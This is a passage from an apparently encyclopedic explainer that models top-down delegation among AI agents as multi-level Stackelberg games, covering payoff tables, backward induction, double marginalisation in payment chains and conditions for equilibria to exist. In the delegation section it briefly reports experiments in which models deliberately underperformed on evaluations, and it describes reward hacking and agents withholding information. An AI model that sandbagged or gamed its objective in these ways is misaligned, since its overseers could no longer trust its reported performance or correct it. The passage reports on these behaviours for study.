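# Multi-level Stackelberg games as a model of top-down delegation among AI agents

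## What is a leader-follower game, and how does it describe delegation?

A multi-level Stackelberg game is a mathematical model of agents who decide in order, from top to bottom. Each agent sees the choices made above it and anticipates the responses below it. The smallest version has two agents, a leader who chooses first and a follower who observes that choice and then responds. Researchers now use these games to study AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that work through a task in many steps and can delegate parts of it to other such programs.

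The model comes from economics. Heinrich von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 2011, describes a market in which one firm moves first and the others follow. It reworked older theories by Antoine Augustin Cournot and Joseph Bertrand, in which two sellers compete and neither leads.

### A game with two players

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number, and a player prefers outcomes with higher payoffs. The payoff can represent money, the quality of a piece of work minus the cost of producing it, or someone else's welfare, so the theory doesn't assume that players are selfish.

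*Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the following two-player game to show that the outcome can depend on who moves first. Each player has two actions, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

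Suppose both players choose at the same time. A player's best response is an action that gives it the highest payoff against a particular action by the other player. The row player's best response is Bottom whether the column player picks Left, where Bottom gives it 80 rather than 40, or Right, where Bottom gives it 20 rather than 0. So the row player plays Bottom. The column player can work this out and plays Right, its best response to Bottom. Bottom and Right together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both players get 20, even though both would get 40 at Top and Left.

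Now suppose the row player chooses first, and the column player sees the choice, which can't be reversed. If the row player plays Top, the column player answers Left, which gives it 40 rather than 0. If the row player plays Bottom, the column player answers Right. The row player therefore gets 40 from Top and 20 from Bottom, so it picks Top and the outcome is (40, 40). This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower responds optimally to what it sees and the leader makes the choice that is best for itself given that response. Solving the last mover's problem first and working back to the first mover's is called backward induction.

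The row player does better here because it has given up an option. If it could still move after the column player had settled on Left, it would switch from Top to Bottom, collect 80 and leave the column player with nothing. A column player who foresees the switch plays Right from the start, and both end up with 20. Commitment, meaning a choice that a player cannot revise after those below have responded, prevents the switch. A promise to play Top would achieve nothing, because the row player would make that promise whether or not it meant to keep it.

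Leading doesn't always pay. If the column player commits first, the row player answers Bottom to either choice, so the column player picks Right and the outcome is (20, 20), the same as with simultaneous play. (The column player would much rather follow, since it gets 40 that way.) A leader gains over a simultaneous mover only when its choice changes what the follower does. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same point with calculus, for choices that vary continuously, such as a budget. Write $x$ for the leader's choice, $y^*(x)$ for the follower's best response and $u_L$ for the leader's payoff. With one-dimensional choices, the effect of a small change in $x$ is

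$$\frac{du_L}{dx} = \frac{\partial u_L}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial u_L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy^*}{dx}.$$

A player who moves at the same time as the other considers only the first term. The second term is the leader's influence on the follower, which is effectively zero for the column player in the table.

Moving first can also help when the players have no conflict. Liu and colleagues give a game with three actions per player in which both players always receive the same payoff. It has three Nash equilibria, worth 10, 8 and 2. Players who choose simultaneously may settle on a poor equilibrium, or fail to coordinate and get as little as −10. If one player leads, it can pick its action from the equilibrium worth 10, and the follower will pick the matching action. This matters for AI agents because much of the difficulty in getting them to work together is coordination rather than disagreement.

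### When the follower is indifferent

So far the follower has always had a single best response, but it can have several. The best-response set contains every choice that is optimal for the follower given what the leader has done, and the leader may care a great deal which one the follower picks.

Change one number in the table, so that the column player receives 40 instead of 0 at Top and Right. After Top, the column player now gets 40 either way, while the row player gets 40 from Left and nothing from Right. Optimistic tie-breaking assumes that the follower picks the option that is best for its leader. The row player then commits to Top and receives 40. Pessimistic tie-breaking assumes the worst option for the leader, which makes Top worth 0, so the row player commits to Bottom and settles for 20. With $BR(x)$ for the best-response set, the leader solves one of two problems:

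$$\max_x \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y) \quad \text{(optimistic)}, \qquad \max_x \min_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y) \quad \text{(pessimistic)}.$$

Game theorists also call the solutions strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria.

A leader who optimises will often push the follower towards an exact tie between its options. Garrido-Merchán works through a case in which the leader can commit to a probability. The leader's first action pays it 2 or 4, depending on whether the follower answers with its own first or second action; the leader's second action pays 1 or 3. The follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. With simultaneous play, the leader always uses its first action, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 2. Now suppose the leader commits to playing its first action with probability $p$, and the follower sees $p$ but not the result of the draw. For any $p$ below one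 half, the follower chooses its second action, and the leader earns $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$ on average. The leader therefore gains by raising $p$ towards one half, where the follower becomes indifferent. At that point, the leader earns 3.5 under optimistic tie-breaking and 1.5 under pessimistic tie-breaking. A pessimistic leader therefore has to keep $p$ slightly below one half, so it can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it.

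The same method works in the original table. If the row player commits to Top with probability one third, the column player is indifferent. With optimistic tie-breaking, the row player then has an expected payoff of about 66.7, compared with 40 from committing to Top outright. The column player's expected payoff is 13.3, less than it would get without a leader.

Garrido-Merchán credits Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir with the general result that a leader who can commit to probabilities gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This can fail if the leader cannot randomise. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so a leader who must show its coin first loses every time.

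### Delegation as a game

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the division of a task into parts. Its example of a hierarchical relationship is an orchestrating agent that assigns a task to a sub-agent. The paper connects delegation to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal hands a task to an agent whose motivations differ from its own, and the agent may act on those motivations or withhold information.

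Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how the arrangement works in current software. A lead agent receives a task, plans it, does some of the work itself and sends the rest to subagents, which return results for the lead agent to combine. In a code review, for example, one subagent might look for security flaws while another checks test coverage. The person who asked for the review, the lead agent and the subagents make up three levels.

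| Level | Who decides | Action | What the payoff might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person or organisation (the principal) | A budget, an instruction or a reward rate | Value of the result minus its cost |
| 2 | An orchestrating agent | A division of the task, with an instruction for each part | Success on the whole task as the principal measures it |
| 3 | Agents that carry out subtasks | A piece of work, such as code or a set of search results | Success on its own subtask minus the cost of the attempt |

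The orchestrating agent is a follower to the principal and a leader to the agents below it. In longer chains, the same two-player reasoning applies at every level.

A single action can have many parts. According to Anthropic's account of its research system, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Providing all of these counts as one action by the lead agent. In *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator's action is a list of subtasks, one per worker, and each worker's action is the partial solution it returns. A worker's payoff depends on its own subtask. The orchestrator's payoff is the sum of the workers' payoffs plus terms for how well the pieces fit together, since two workers can each write good code with incompatible interfaces. With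 several workers on one level, the orchestrator has to anticipate a Nash equilibrium among them, or something close to one, rather than a single best response.

The action can also be a price. In Wang (2026), *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, a controller commits to a quality target $q$ and a subsidy $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An executing agent observes both and decides how much of the conversation to keep in view, how detailed a prompt to write and how much to spend on tools. Its payoff is

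$$U_F = w_Q Q - w_C(1-\alpha)T - w_G\max(q - Q,\,0),$$

where $Q$ is the quality achieved, $T$ is the cost in tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and the $w$'s are weights. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the executor counts only half of the true token cost, so expensive actions that raise quality become more attractive to it. The last term penalises it for missing the target. The controller never sets the three resource decisions itself, and Wang treats this as the essential difference from direct control. If a superior could dictate every detail of the work, there would be no follower's problem left to solve.

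The payoff column is the least certain part of the table. A person can usually say roughly what they want from a task, but a language model has no list of payoffs that anyone can inspect. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. They also point out that a flawed objective is enough to cause problems, because an agent can score well on it and still miss its purpose. Garrido-Merchán describes such reward hacking as a follower doing its job under a badly specified commitment. On this reading, the payoff summarizes what the agent's training and instructions lead it to pursue, and the game can be useful even if nothing inside the agent resembles a preference.

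It is also unclear how much AI work has this top-down shape. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they face long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. That favours the kind of system the game describes. But Anthropic's October guidance, *Building agents* (2026), advises many businesses to merge their planners and specialist subagents back into a single agent, which often gave better results at lower cost. It still recommends subagents for parallel work and for tasks that would overload one agent's context, the text it can take into account at once.

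### What the mapping assumes

Treating delegation as a Stackelberg game takes five assumptions, and real agents can break any of them.

- The order is fixed. Each agent moves once, and everyone knows who moves when. An orchestrator that reads a subagent's report and then rewrites the instruction has started a second round, which the simple game leaves out. Some designs have no top at all: in the one that Anthropic calls shared state, agents read from and write to a common store without a coordinator.
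- Commitments bind. If a principal can cut the budget halfway through, a sensible orchestrator will plan for the cut, much as the column player plans for the switch to Bottom. Wang's controller can hold its signal fixed for several steps, and a cap limits how far the subsidy moves in one turn. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen model weights as a machine-learning counterpart of a credible promise.
- Followers observe the choices above them. A leader whose policy the follower cannot see is, as Garrido-Merchán puts it, not a leader. If the column player couldn't see the row player's choice, the row player would go back to Bottom and both would be back at 20.
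- Superiors know the payoffs of those below them, because they need these to predict the responses. Wang regards both the payoffs and the responses of language-model agents as unknown, noisy and expensive to evaluate, and so estimates the executor's behaviour from examples. The estimate is good only while the behaviour stays the same, and a model update or a new prompt template can change it.
- Followers respond optimally. Chen and colleagues relax this a little: their workers stop improving once the remaining gain falls below a threshold, which is higher when the subtasks interact more strongly. Wang keeps optimal response in the definition of the game, but says explicitly that this is no proof that the executor is a perfectly rational agent.

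## How is a game with three or more levels written down and solved?

In a two-level game, the leader's problem contains the follower's problem. With a third level, the follower's problem contains another, so the definition has to be recursive. It starts with the bottom agent, which has no follower to anticipate, and builds each higher agent's problem around the problem of the agent below.

### The recursive definition

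Number the levels from 1 at the top to $k$ at the bottom. The agent at level $i$ makes a choice $x_i$ and receives a payoff $u_i(x_1,\dots,x_k)$, which can depend on everyone's choices. By the time the bottom agent moves, it can take every other choice as given. Its best-response set is

$$BR_k(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}) = \arg\max_{x_k}\; u_k(x_1,\dots,x_k),$$

where "arg max" means the choices that achieve the highest payoff, rather than the payoff itself. For an agent at any higher level $i$,

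$$BR_i(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = \arg\max_{x_i,\dots,x_k}\;\{\,u_i(x_1,\dots,x_k) \;:\; (x_{i+1},\dots,x_k)\in BR_{i+1}(x_1,\dots,x_i)\,\}.$$

The brackets on the left contain the choices that the levels above have already made. The variables under the "arg max" are the agent's own choice and every choice further down. The condition after the colon limits those lower choices to ones that the agents below would make after seeing $x_1$ to $x_i$. The top agent has nobody above it, so $BR_1$ depends on no earlier choices, and any member of it is a hierarchical equilibrium of the whole game. *Monte Carlo Optimization for Solving Multilevel Stackelberg Games* (Koirala and Laine, 2023) uses the same recursion but minimises costs instead of maximising payoffs.

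Agent $i$ controls only $x_i$, although the notation might suggest that it picks everything from $x_i$ downwards. The responses of the agents below determine the rest, except where those agents are indifferent. Taken literally, the formula breaks such ties optimistically, and a tie at the bottom of three levels is broken first by the preference of the immediate superior. Suppose a worker is indifferent between a short report and a long one, the orchestrator slightly prefers the short one, and the principal strongly prefers the long one. The formula selects the short report, and the principal's preference would count only if the orchestrator were also indifferent. *Stochastic Multicriteria Decision Problems with Multilevels of Hierarchy* (Basar, 1981) uses a pessimistic version for three levels, in which the top decision maker judges each option by the highest cost that could result from optimal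 responses below.

The recursion puts a middle agent's two roles, follower and leader, into a single problem. As Koirala and Laine point out, such an agent follows every level above it, not just its immediate superior, and leads every level below. So with three levels, the top agent can influence the bottom agent by two routes. Write $r_2(x_1)$ and $r_3(x_1,x_2)$ for the responses of levels 2 and 3, assuming that each is unique and that every choice is a single number. Then a small change in $x_1$ has the effect

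$$\frac{du_1}{dx_1} = \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{dr_2}{dx_1} + \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_3}\left(\frac{\partial r_3}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial r_3}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{dr_2}{dx_1}\right).$$

The bracket contains both routes: the bottom agent reacts to the top agent's choice directly, and it reacts to the middle agent's reaction.

The calculation quickly becomes complicated because the middle agent's response $r_2$ already takes the slope of $r_3$ into account, so the slope of $r_2$ depends on how $r_3$ curves. *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations* (Khan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that deeper hierarchies bring in derivatives of higher and higher order. Even with only two firms setting prices in sequence, *Price Setting on a Network* (Hinnosaar, 2019) finds that the first firm's best price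 has no closed-form expression under logit demand (a smooth curve common in empirical work), so it has to be computed numerically.

Hinnosaar also requires that anyone who influences an agent's superior influences that agent directly. The recursive definition makes the same assumption, because each agent sees every level above it. Without this assumption, choices become signals. For example, a subagent that sees only the orchestrator's instruction may try to infer from it what the principal originally asked for.

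Agents often face constraints too, such as a deadline or a budget. A constraint that involves only choices at an agent's own level and above causes no special trouble. *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) proves that, in linear games, one can move such a constraint into the next agent's problem without changing the solution. A superior that violated it would leave the next agent with no permissible response, so the superior still has to respect it. A linking constraint involves the choices of agents below, as when an orchestrator must keep its subagents' total token use under a cap. The subagents ignore that cap when they respond, so the orchestrator has to find an instruction for which their preferred responses stay under it.

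The nested formulation is needed only when the agents' payoffs differ. Kolstad (1985), in *A Review of the Literature on Bi-Level Mathematical Programming*, distinguishes multilevel problems from decomposition, in which a planner breaks a large problem into smaller ones whose objectives agree with the overall objective. If an orchestrator's subagents all maximise the orchestrator's payoff, the nested problems reduce to a single problem.

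### A payment chain with three levels

Suppose a principal values $x$ units of output at $x$. A worker can produce them at a cost of $x^2/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The principal pays an intermediary a rate $w_1$ per unit, and the intermediary pays the worker $w_2$ per unit and keeps the difference. The principal announces $w_1$, then the intermediary announces $w_2$, then the worker chooses $x$.

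Backward induction starts with the worker, whose payoff is $w_2x - x^2/2$. The derivative is $w_2 - x$, so the worker produces $x = w_2$.

The intermediary knows this, so it maximizes its payoff, $(w_1-w_2)x = (w_1-w_2)w_2$, by setting $w_2 = w_1/2$. Paying less would earn it more per unit, but on fewer units.

The principal knows both responses, so it expects output of $w_1/2$ and a payoff of $(1-w_1)w_1/2$. The best rate is $w_1 = 1/2$. Substituting this rate into the two responses gives $w_2 = 1/4$ and $x = 1/4$.

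For comparison, suppose the principal pays the worker directly at a rate $w$. The worker produces $x = w$, so the principal maximises $(1-w)w$ by setting $w = 1/2$, and output is also $1/2$. The efficient output maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. Payments cancel out of that sum, leaving $x - x^2/2$, so the efficient output is 1.

| | Output | Principal | Intermediary | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
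| Through an intermediary | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 7/32 |
| Direct delegation | 1/2 | 1/4 | none | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Efficient output | 1 | depends on payments | none | depends on payments | 1/2 |

Adding the intermediary halves the output and the principal's payoff, and cuts the worker's payoff to a quarter of its former value. The intermediary gains only 1/16, so the principal could pay it that much to step aside and still be better off.

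This intermediary does nothing useful, whereas a real orchestrating agent plans the work and combines the results. Suppose the intermediary raises the value of each unit from 1 to $v$. The same calculation then gives the principal $v^2/8$, which exceeds the 1/4 from direct delegation only if $v$ is above $\sqrt{2}$, so the intermediary would have to make the output about 41% more valuable before the principal preferred to use it.

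The result also depends on the intermediary valuing what it keeps, as a contractor naturally would. For an AI agent, the rates would have to represent something like reward or a resource budget, and the agent would have to benefit from keeping some of it. If the intermediary instead cared about the principal's payoff as much as its own, it would maximise $(1-w_2)w_2$ and set $w_2 = 1/2$ whatever rate it received, which would restore the output of direct delegation.

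### Why taking turns gives a different answer

Letting the agents take turns, each switching to its best choice while the others' current choices stay fixed, leads away from the equilibrium above, even if they start there with $w_1 = 1/2$, $w_2 = 1/4$ and $x = 1/4$. The principal goes first. With output held at 1/4, it gains nothing by paying, so it cuts $w_1$ to 0. The intermediary now loses money on every unit and cuts $w_2$ to 0. The worker then produces nothing.

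The process has found a Nash equilibrium in which everyone gets 0. The game has no better one, because whenever output is positive, someone further up could gain by paying less for it. Backward induction avoids this because the principal compares rates by the output each would lead to, rather than by the current output.

Koirala and Laine criticise several published methods for three-level problems, including models of supply chains, for optimising each level in turn. They argue that such methods suit Nash problems but don't converge to the Stackelberg equilibrium, because they leave out how the lower levels will react. The same presumably applies to AI agents that keep adjusting to each other's latest output.

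### Longer chains and double marginalisation

The three-level calculation extends to any number of levels. Let $w_i$ be the rate that the agent at level $i$ pays the agent below, and let $w_0 = 1$ be the value of a unit to the principal. Suppose that output is a fixed fraction $c$ of the rate $w_i$. This is true for the worker's immediate superior, with $c = 1$. Agent $i$ then maximises

$$(w_{i-1}-w_i)\,c\,w_i,$$

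so it sets $w_i = w_{i-1}/2$. Output is therefore also a fixed fraction, $c/2$, of the rate one level up, and the same argument applies to the next agent. Every agent above the worker passes on half of what it receives. With $k$ levels there are $k-1$ halvings, which gives

$$x = \frac{1}{2^{k-1}}, \qquad u_1 = \left(1-\frac{1}{2}\right)x = \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

With five levels, output is 1/16 and the agents together get about 12% of the efficient total. The principal offers a rate of 1/2 however long the chain is, so its own terms reveal nothing about how much the lower levels are losing. (With $k = 1$ the formulas describe a principal that does the work itself, with output 1 and payoff 1/2.)

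Economists call this double marginalisation. Agent $i$ takes a margin $p_i = w_{i-1}-w_i$, the difference between the rate it receives and the rate it pays, and ignores the income the others lose when output falls as a result. The usual setting is a chain of sellers, each adding a markup before the product reaches consumers. Here, the worker receives what is left of each unit's value after all the margins, so output is $1 - (p_1+\dots+p_{k-1})$. This is a linear demand curve with the sum of the margins as the price.

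*Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces double marginalization to Cournot's 1838 book, in which one monopolist sells copper and another sells zinc to makers of brass. Cournot found that a merger of the two would benefit both buyers and sellers. A year later, the engineer Charles Ellet calculated that splitting a transport line between two companies would raise the toll by a third. In both analyses the sellers choose at the same time. Francis Edgeworth had them choose in sequence in 1897. Most economists now cite a 1950 article by Joseph Spengler, though Linnemer notes that it contains no formal proof, and the phrase "double marginalization" seems to have first appeared in print only in the early 1980s. Linnemer found no earlier treatment of $n$ successive monopolies and so worked out the case. With linear demand, the resulting price formula implies that output is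 $1/2^n$ of the efficient level. This matches the payment chain, in which $n = k-1$ agents take a margin.

Part of the loss comes from the order of moves. If the principal and the intermediary set their margins simultaneously, each would take 1/3 and output would be 1/3, compared with 1/4 when the principal goes first. A principal that goes first knows that for every extra cent it keeps, the intermediary will cut its own margin by half a cent. Output therefore falls by less than it would if the intermediary's margin were fixed, so the principal raises its margin to 1/2. Its payoff rises from 1/9 to 1/8, while the intermediary's falls from 1/9 to 1/16 and the worker's from 1/18 to 1/32. The principal's commitment helps only the principal, whereas the row player's commitment in the previous section's table game helped both players.

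Hinnosaar shows that this holds quite generally. Under some conditions on demand, the total markup is larger when firms influence one another than when the same firms act independently. Linnemer finds the opposite for very convex demand, which Hinnosaar's conditions rule out.

Competition between intermediaries can remove the loss. If two identical intermediaries bid for the same worker's output, they would push $w_2$ up to $w_1$, and output would return to 1/2. *Competition and Structure in Serial Supply Chains with Deterministic Demand* gives prices and quantities for less extreme cases, as functions of the number of firms at each tier. The chain also assumes a constant rate per unit, and other payment rules can remove the loss too.

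### From chains to trees

Orchestrating agents usually have several subagents, so the hierarchy branches, and backward induction has to start from a Nash equilibrium among the subagents.

Suppose a principal pays two workers the same rate $w$ and values their total output one for one. The workers share some resource, such as computing capacity, so each one's output raises the other's cost. Worker 1's cost is $x_1^2/2 + x_1x_2/2$, and worker 2's is the same with the subscripts swapped. Worker 1's best response to worker 2 is $x_1 = w - x_2/2$. The workers choose without seeing each other's output, so the principal looks for a pair of outputs that are best responses to each other, which is $x_1 = x_2 = 2w/3$. It then maximises its payoff, $(1-w)\cdot 4w/3$, by setting $w = 1/2$. Each worker produces 1/3, compared with 1/2 if neither raised the other's cost.

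Khan and colleagues define this for trees of any depth. Draw an arrow from each agent to its direct followers, and allow each agent at most one direct leader. The result is a tree, or several separate trees. For agent $i$, let $L(i)$ be everyone above it on its branch, $F(i)$ everyone below it, and $N(i)$ everyone else. In a mixed-hierarchy equilibrium, every agent $i$ satisfies

$$(x_i^*,\,x_{F(i)}^*) \in \arg\max_{x_i,\,x_{F(i)}} u_i\big(x_{L(i)}^*,\,x_i,\,x_{F(i)},\,x_{N(i)}^*\big),$$

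where each follower's choice must be its best response to the choices above it, and a star marks an equilibrium choice. When agent $i$ considers a different choice, it expects its followers to adjust and expects everyone in $N(i)$ to stay put. A game without arrows is an ordinary Nash game, and a single line of arrows gives the chain.

The running example is a convoy. Vehicles 1, 2 and 4 drive in one lane, and vehicle 3 is trying to merge into it. Vehicle 1 leads the other three, and vehicle 2 leads vehicle 4.

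| Vehicle | Leaders $L(i)$ | Followers $F(i)$ | Others $N(i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | none | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | none | 3 |

So vehicle 2 anticipates how vehicle 4 will react to it, but treats vehicle 3 as an equal. Khan and colleagues simulated the merge under four hierarchies. Vehicle 3 went in first in the two where vehicle 1 didn't lead it, and behind vehicle 1 in the two where vehicle 1 did. That's only one scenario, but the vehicles were the same each time, so the change in order came from the arrows alone.

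Limiting each agent to one direct leader rules out some plausible arrangements, such as a subagent that takes instructions from two orchestrators. Hinnosaar solves a similar case in which four firms each add a price to the same product. The firms have no costs, and demand is 1 minus the total price. Firm 1 leads firms 3 and 4, while firm 2 leads only firm 4. Firm 4 sees both leaders' prices but has to predict firm 3's. Firm 3 does not see firm 2's price, so it has to predict both that price and firm 4's reaction to it. No firm's problem can be solved first, so simple backward induction does not work. Hinnosaar works out what price each firm would want to charge for a given total price, then finds the one total that is consistent with all four answers. The prices for firms 1 to 4 are 3/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

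Several agents can also share a level without splitting into separate branches. Aminikalibar, Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Strategic Interactions in Multi-Level Stackelberg Games with Non-Follower Agents and Heterogeneous Leaders*, describe a company entering the market for electric-vehicle charging. (They number the levels from the bottom, so their level 3 is level 1 here.)

- At level 1, the entrant chooses where to put its chargers.
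- At level 2, the entrant and the existing providers compete by setting prices.
- At level 3, drivers respond to the prices and the traffic. Drivers of electric vehicles choose a route and a place to charge, and other drivers choose only a route.

The providers' prices at level 2 must form an equilibrium, with each provider anticipating how the drivers will respond. The drivers' routes must also form an equilibrium, because each driver's travel time depends on where the others go. All the drivers respond to all the providers, so the game isn't a tree in Khan and colleagues' sense. The entrant also acts at two levels, first picking locations and later setting prices. A level is therefore a stage at which a set of decisions is made, and one agent can act at more than one level.

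Aminikalibar and colleagues focus mainly on the drivers who never charge. Most models treat them as fixed background traffic, but these drivers avoid roads that charging stations have made busy, which changes travel times for everyone else. Aminikalibar and colleagues argue that leaving out this reaction distorts predictions about where chargers are worth building. This seems plausible, though the three-page abstract includes no computed equilibria to show how large the distortion is. The researchers expect the same structure in computing markets, where unrelated users slow each other down by sharing capacity.

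### Where the form comes from

Researchers in military planning, economic policy and control engineering arrived at nested problems of this kind in the 1970s. In 1973 and 1974, Jerome Bracken and James McGill published a series of papers on warfare. In one example that Kolstad describes, a planner looks for the cheapest way to base bombers so that a given number survive, knowing that the enemy will position its submarines to destroy as many as possible.

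Another early model, by Cassidy and colleagues in 1971, dealt with the allocation of US federal money. Koirala and Laine count three levels in it (federal, state and municipal), while Kolstad describes only the federal government and the states.

Kolstad dates the first explicit treatment in economics to work by Wilfred Candler and Roger Norton in 1977. Their *Multi-level programming and development policy* splits a policy question into a "behavioral" problem, which forecasts how the economy will react to a policy, and a "policy" problem, which chooses among the possible outcomes. Earlier optimisation models had dealt with only one or the other. Applied to Mexican agriculture, the combined approach suggested that what the sector could technically produce might be quite irrelevant to policy, because farmers had their own preferences and a government could choose only among outcomes that its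 subsidies and taxes would lead them to produce. According to Kolstad, Candler and Norton found better policies, but irregularities in the combined problem made it hard to tell whether a solution was the best overall.

Control engineers extended the leader-follower game to systems that change over time. *Multilevel Stackelberg strategies in linear-quadratic systems* (Medanic and Radojevic, 1978) derives strategies for several levels in which each agent fixes its whole plan at the start. *Feedback Stackelberg strategy for M-level hierarchical games* (Gardner and Cruz, 1978) treats a line of $M$ agents whose choices at each moment depend on the current state of the system, and gives conditions under which a solution exists and is unique.

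Basar's 1981 paper defined hierarchical equilibrium for three decision makers and noted that the concept extends to any number. The top decision maker announces in advance how it will react to the other two's actions, which it can see before it acts. In the cases Basar solves, this makes the other two minimise the top decision maker's cost instead of their own, so the top decision maker does far better than the principal does in the payment chain.

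## When does an equilibrium exist?

Backward induction works only if each agent has a best choice when its turn comes. Every agent in the payment chain had one, but an agent can also face options that keep getting better with no best one. If the top agent has no best choice, the game has no hierarchical equilibrium. Whether this can happen depends on the number of levels and on who benefits when a follower is indifferent between options.

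### Finite games

If each agent has finitely many options and sees every choice made above it, backward induction always finds an equilibrium. From the bottom up, each agent compares a finite list of outcomes, which must contain a best one, possibly tied. *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (He and Sun, 2020) traces this result to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1913. The result also holds under pessimistic tie-breaking, since a pessimistic superior still chooses from a finite list.

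In matching pennies, if both players show their coins at once, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always rather have shown the other face. If one player goes first and the other sees that choice before responding, an equilibrium exists, but the leader always loses.

Strictly speaking, language-model agents play finite games, because a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only a finite, though enormous, number of possible instructions. But the game models in the previous sections treat budgets, rates and quality targets as continuous, and with continuous choices an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist.

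### Two levels with continuous choices

A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. The rates from 0 to 1 form a compact set if 1 is included. Without 1, an agent that wants the highest possible rate has no best choice, because it could always choose a higher one. A continuous payoff reaches its maximum on any non-empty compact set.

Let the leader choose $x$ from a compact set $X$ and the follower choose $y$ from a compact set $Y$. Both sets are fixed, so the leader's choice affects what the follower wants but not what it may do. If the payoffs are continuous and ties are broken optimistically, an equilibrium exists. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, proves this by considering every pair in which the follower responds optimally:

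$$G = \{(x,y) : x \in X,\; y \in BR(x)\}.$$

Take a sequence of pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ in $G$ that approaches a limit $(x,y)$. Since $y_n$ is a best response to $x_n$, any alternative $y'$ in $Y$ satisfies

$$u_F(x_n,y_n) \ge u_F(x_n,y').$$

The payoff is continuous, so the inequality still holds in the limit: $u_F(x,y) \ge u_F(x,y')$. That makes $y$ a best response to $x$, and the limit belongs to $G$. So $G$ contains its limit points, and it is bounded because $X$ and $Y$ are, which makes it compact. An optimistic leader picks the pair in $G$ that it likes best, and such a pair exists because the leader's payoff is continuous as well. (This covers leaders who commit to an action; the existence of an optimal rule is a separate question.)

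A pessimistic leader cannot choose freely from $G$, so an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. This is why the pessimistic leader in the first section, who committed to a probability, could get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it. *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations of nonlinear pessimistic bilevel* (2026) notes that a pessimistic problem may have no solution even when all sets are compact, all functions are continuous and the follower's problem is convex.

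### Where the argument breaks at a third level

With three levels, optimistic tie-breaking no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Suppose a worker writes a report of length $\ell$ between 0 and 1, and a principal sets a penalty $s$ between 0 and 1 per unit of length. The worker cares only about the penalty, so its cost is $s\ell$. The principal dislikes both long reports and enforcing the penalty, so its cost is $s + \ell$. An orchestrator sits between them and wants the report to be as long as possible. The orchestrator's own choice, such as the report's format, affects nobody's cost.

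Any positive penalty, however small, makes the worker write the shortest report, and the principal's cost is $s$. With no penalty, the worker is indifferent. Optimistic tie-breaking favours its immediate superior, the orchestrator, so the worker writes the long report the orchestrator prefers, and the principal's cost jumps to 1. The principal therefore wants the smallest positive penalty, but no such penalty exists.

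The two-level proof fails for this game, even though every set is compact and fixed and every cost is continuous. In that proof, the follower could choose the alternative $y'$ at every point of the sequence, so the inequality also held in the limit. A middle agent's alternatives are pairs, made of its own choice and a best response from the agent below, and a response can be optimal at the limit without being optimal anywhere near it. Here, the long report is a best response when the penalty $s$ is zero, but not when it is positive. The short report is therefore the best the orchestrator can get at every positive penalty, but not at $s = 0$, where the principal needed it to be optimal for an equilibrium to exist.

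In Salas's simple example of such a jump, a set contains only 0 while $t$ is below 1, and every number from 0 to 1 once $t$ reaches 1. Nothing disappears in the limit, but new options appear all at once. Best-response sets can behave like this even when payoffs are smooth.

### Two linear examples

*Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) shows that an equilibrium can fail to exist even when every cost and constraint is linear. In its three-level example, each agent chooses a number between 0 and 1.

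| Level | Chooses | Minimises | Further constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | $x_2 - x_1$ | none |
| 2 | $x_2$ | $-x_2$ | $x_2 \le x_1$ and $x_3 = 0$ |
| 3 | $x_3$ | $-x_3$ | $x_3 \le x_2$ and $x_3 \le 1 - x_2$ |

The bottom agent makes $x_3$ as large as it can, so $x_3 = \min\{x_2,\, 1-x_2\}$. The middle agent must keep $x_3$ at 0, which leaves only $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. It prefers 1 but may choose it only if $x_1 = 1$, so it chooses 0 when $x_1 < 1$ and 1 when $x_1 = 1$.

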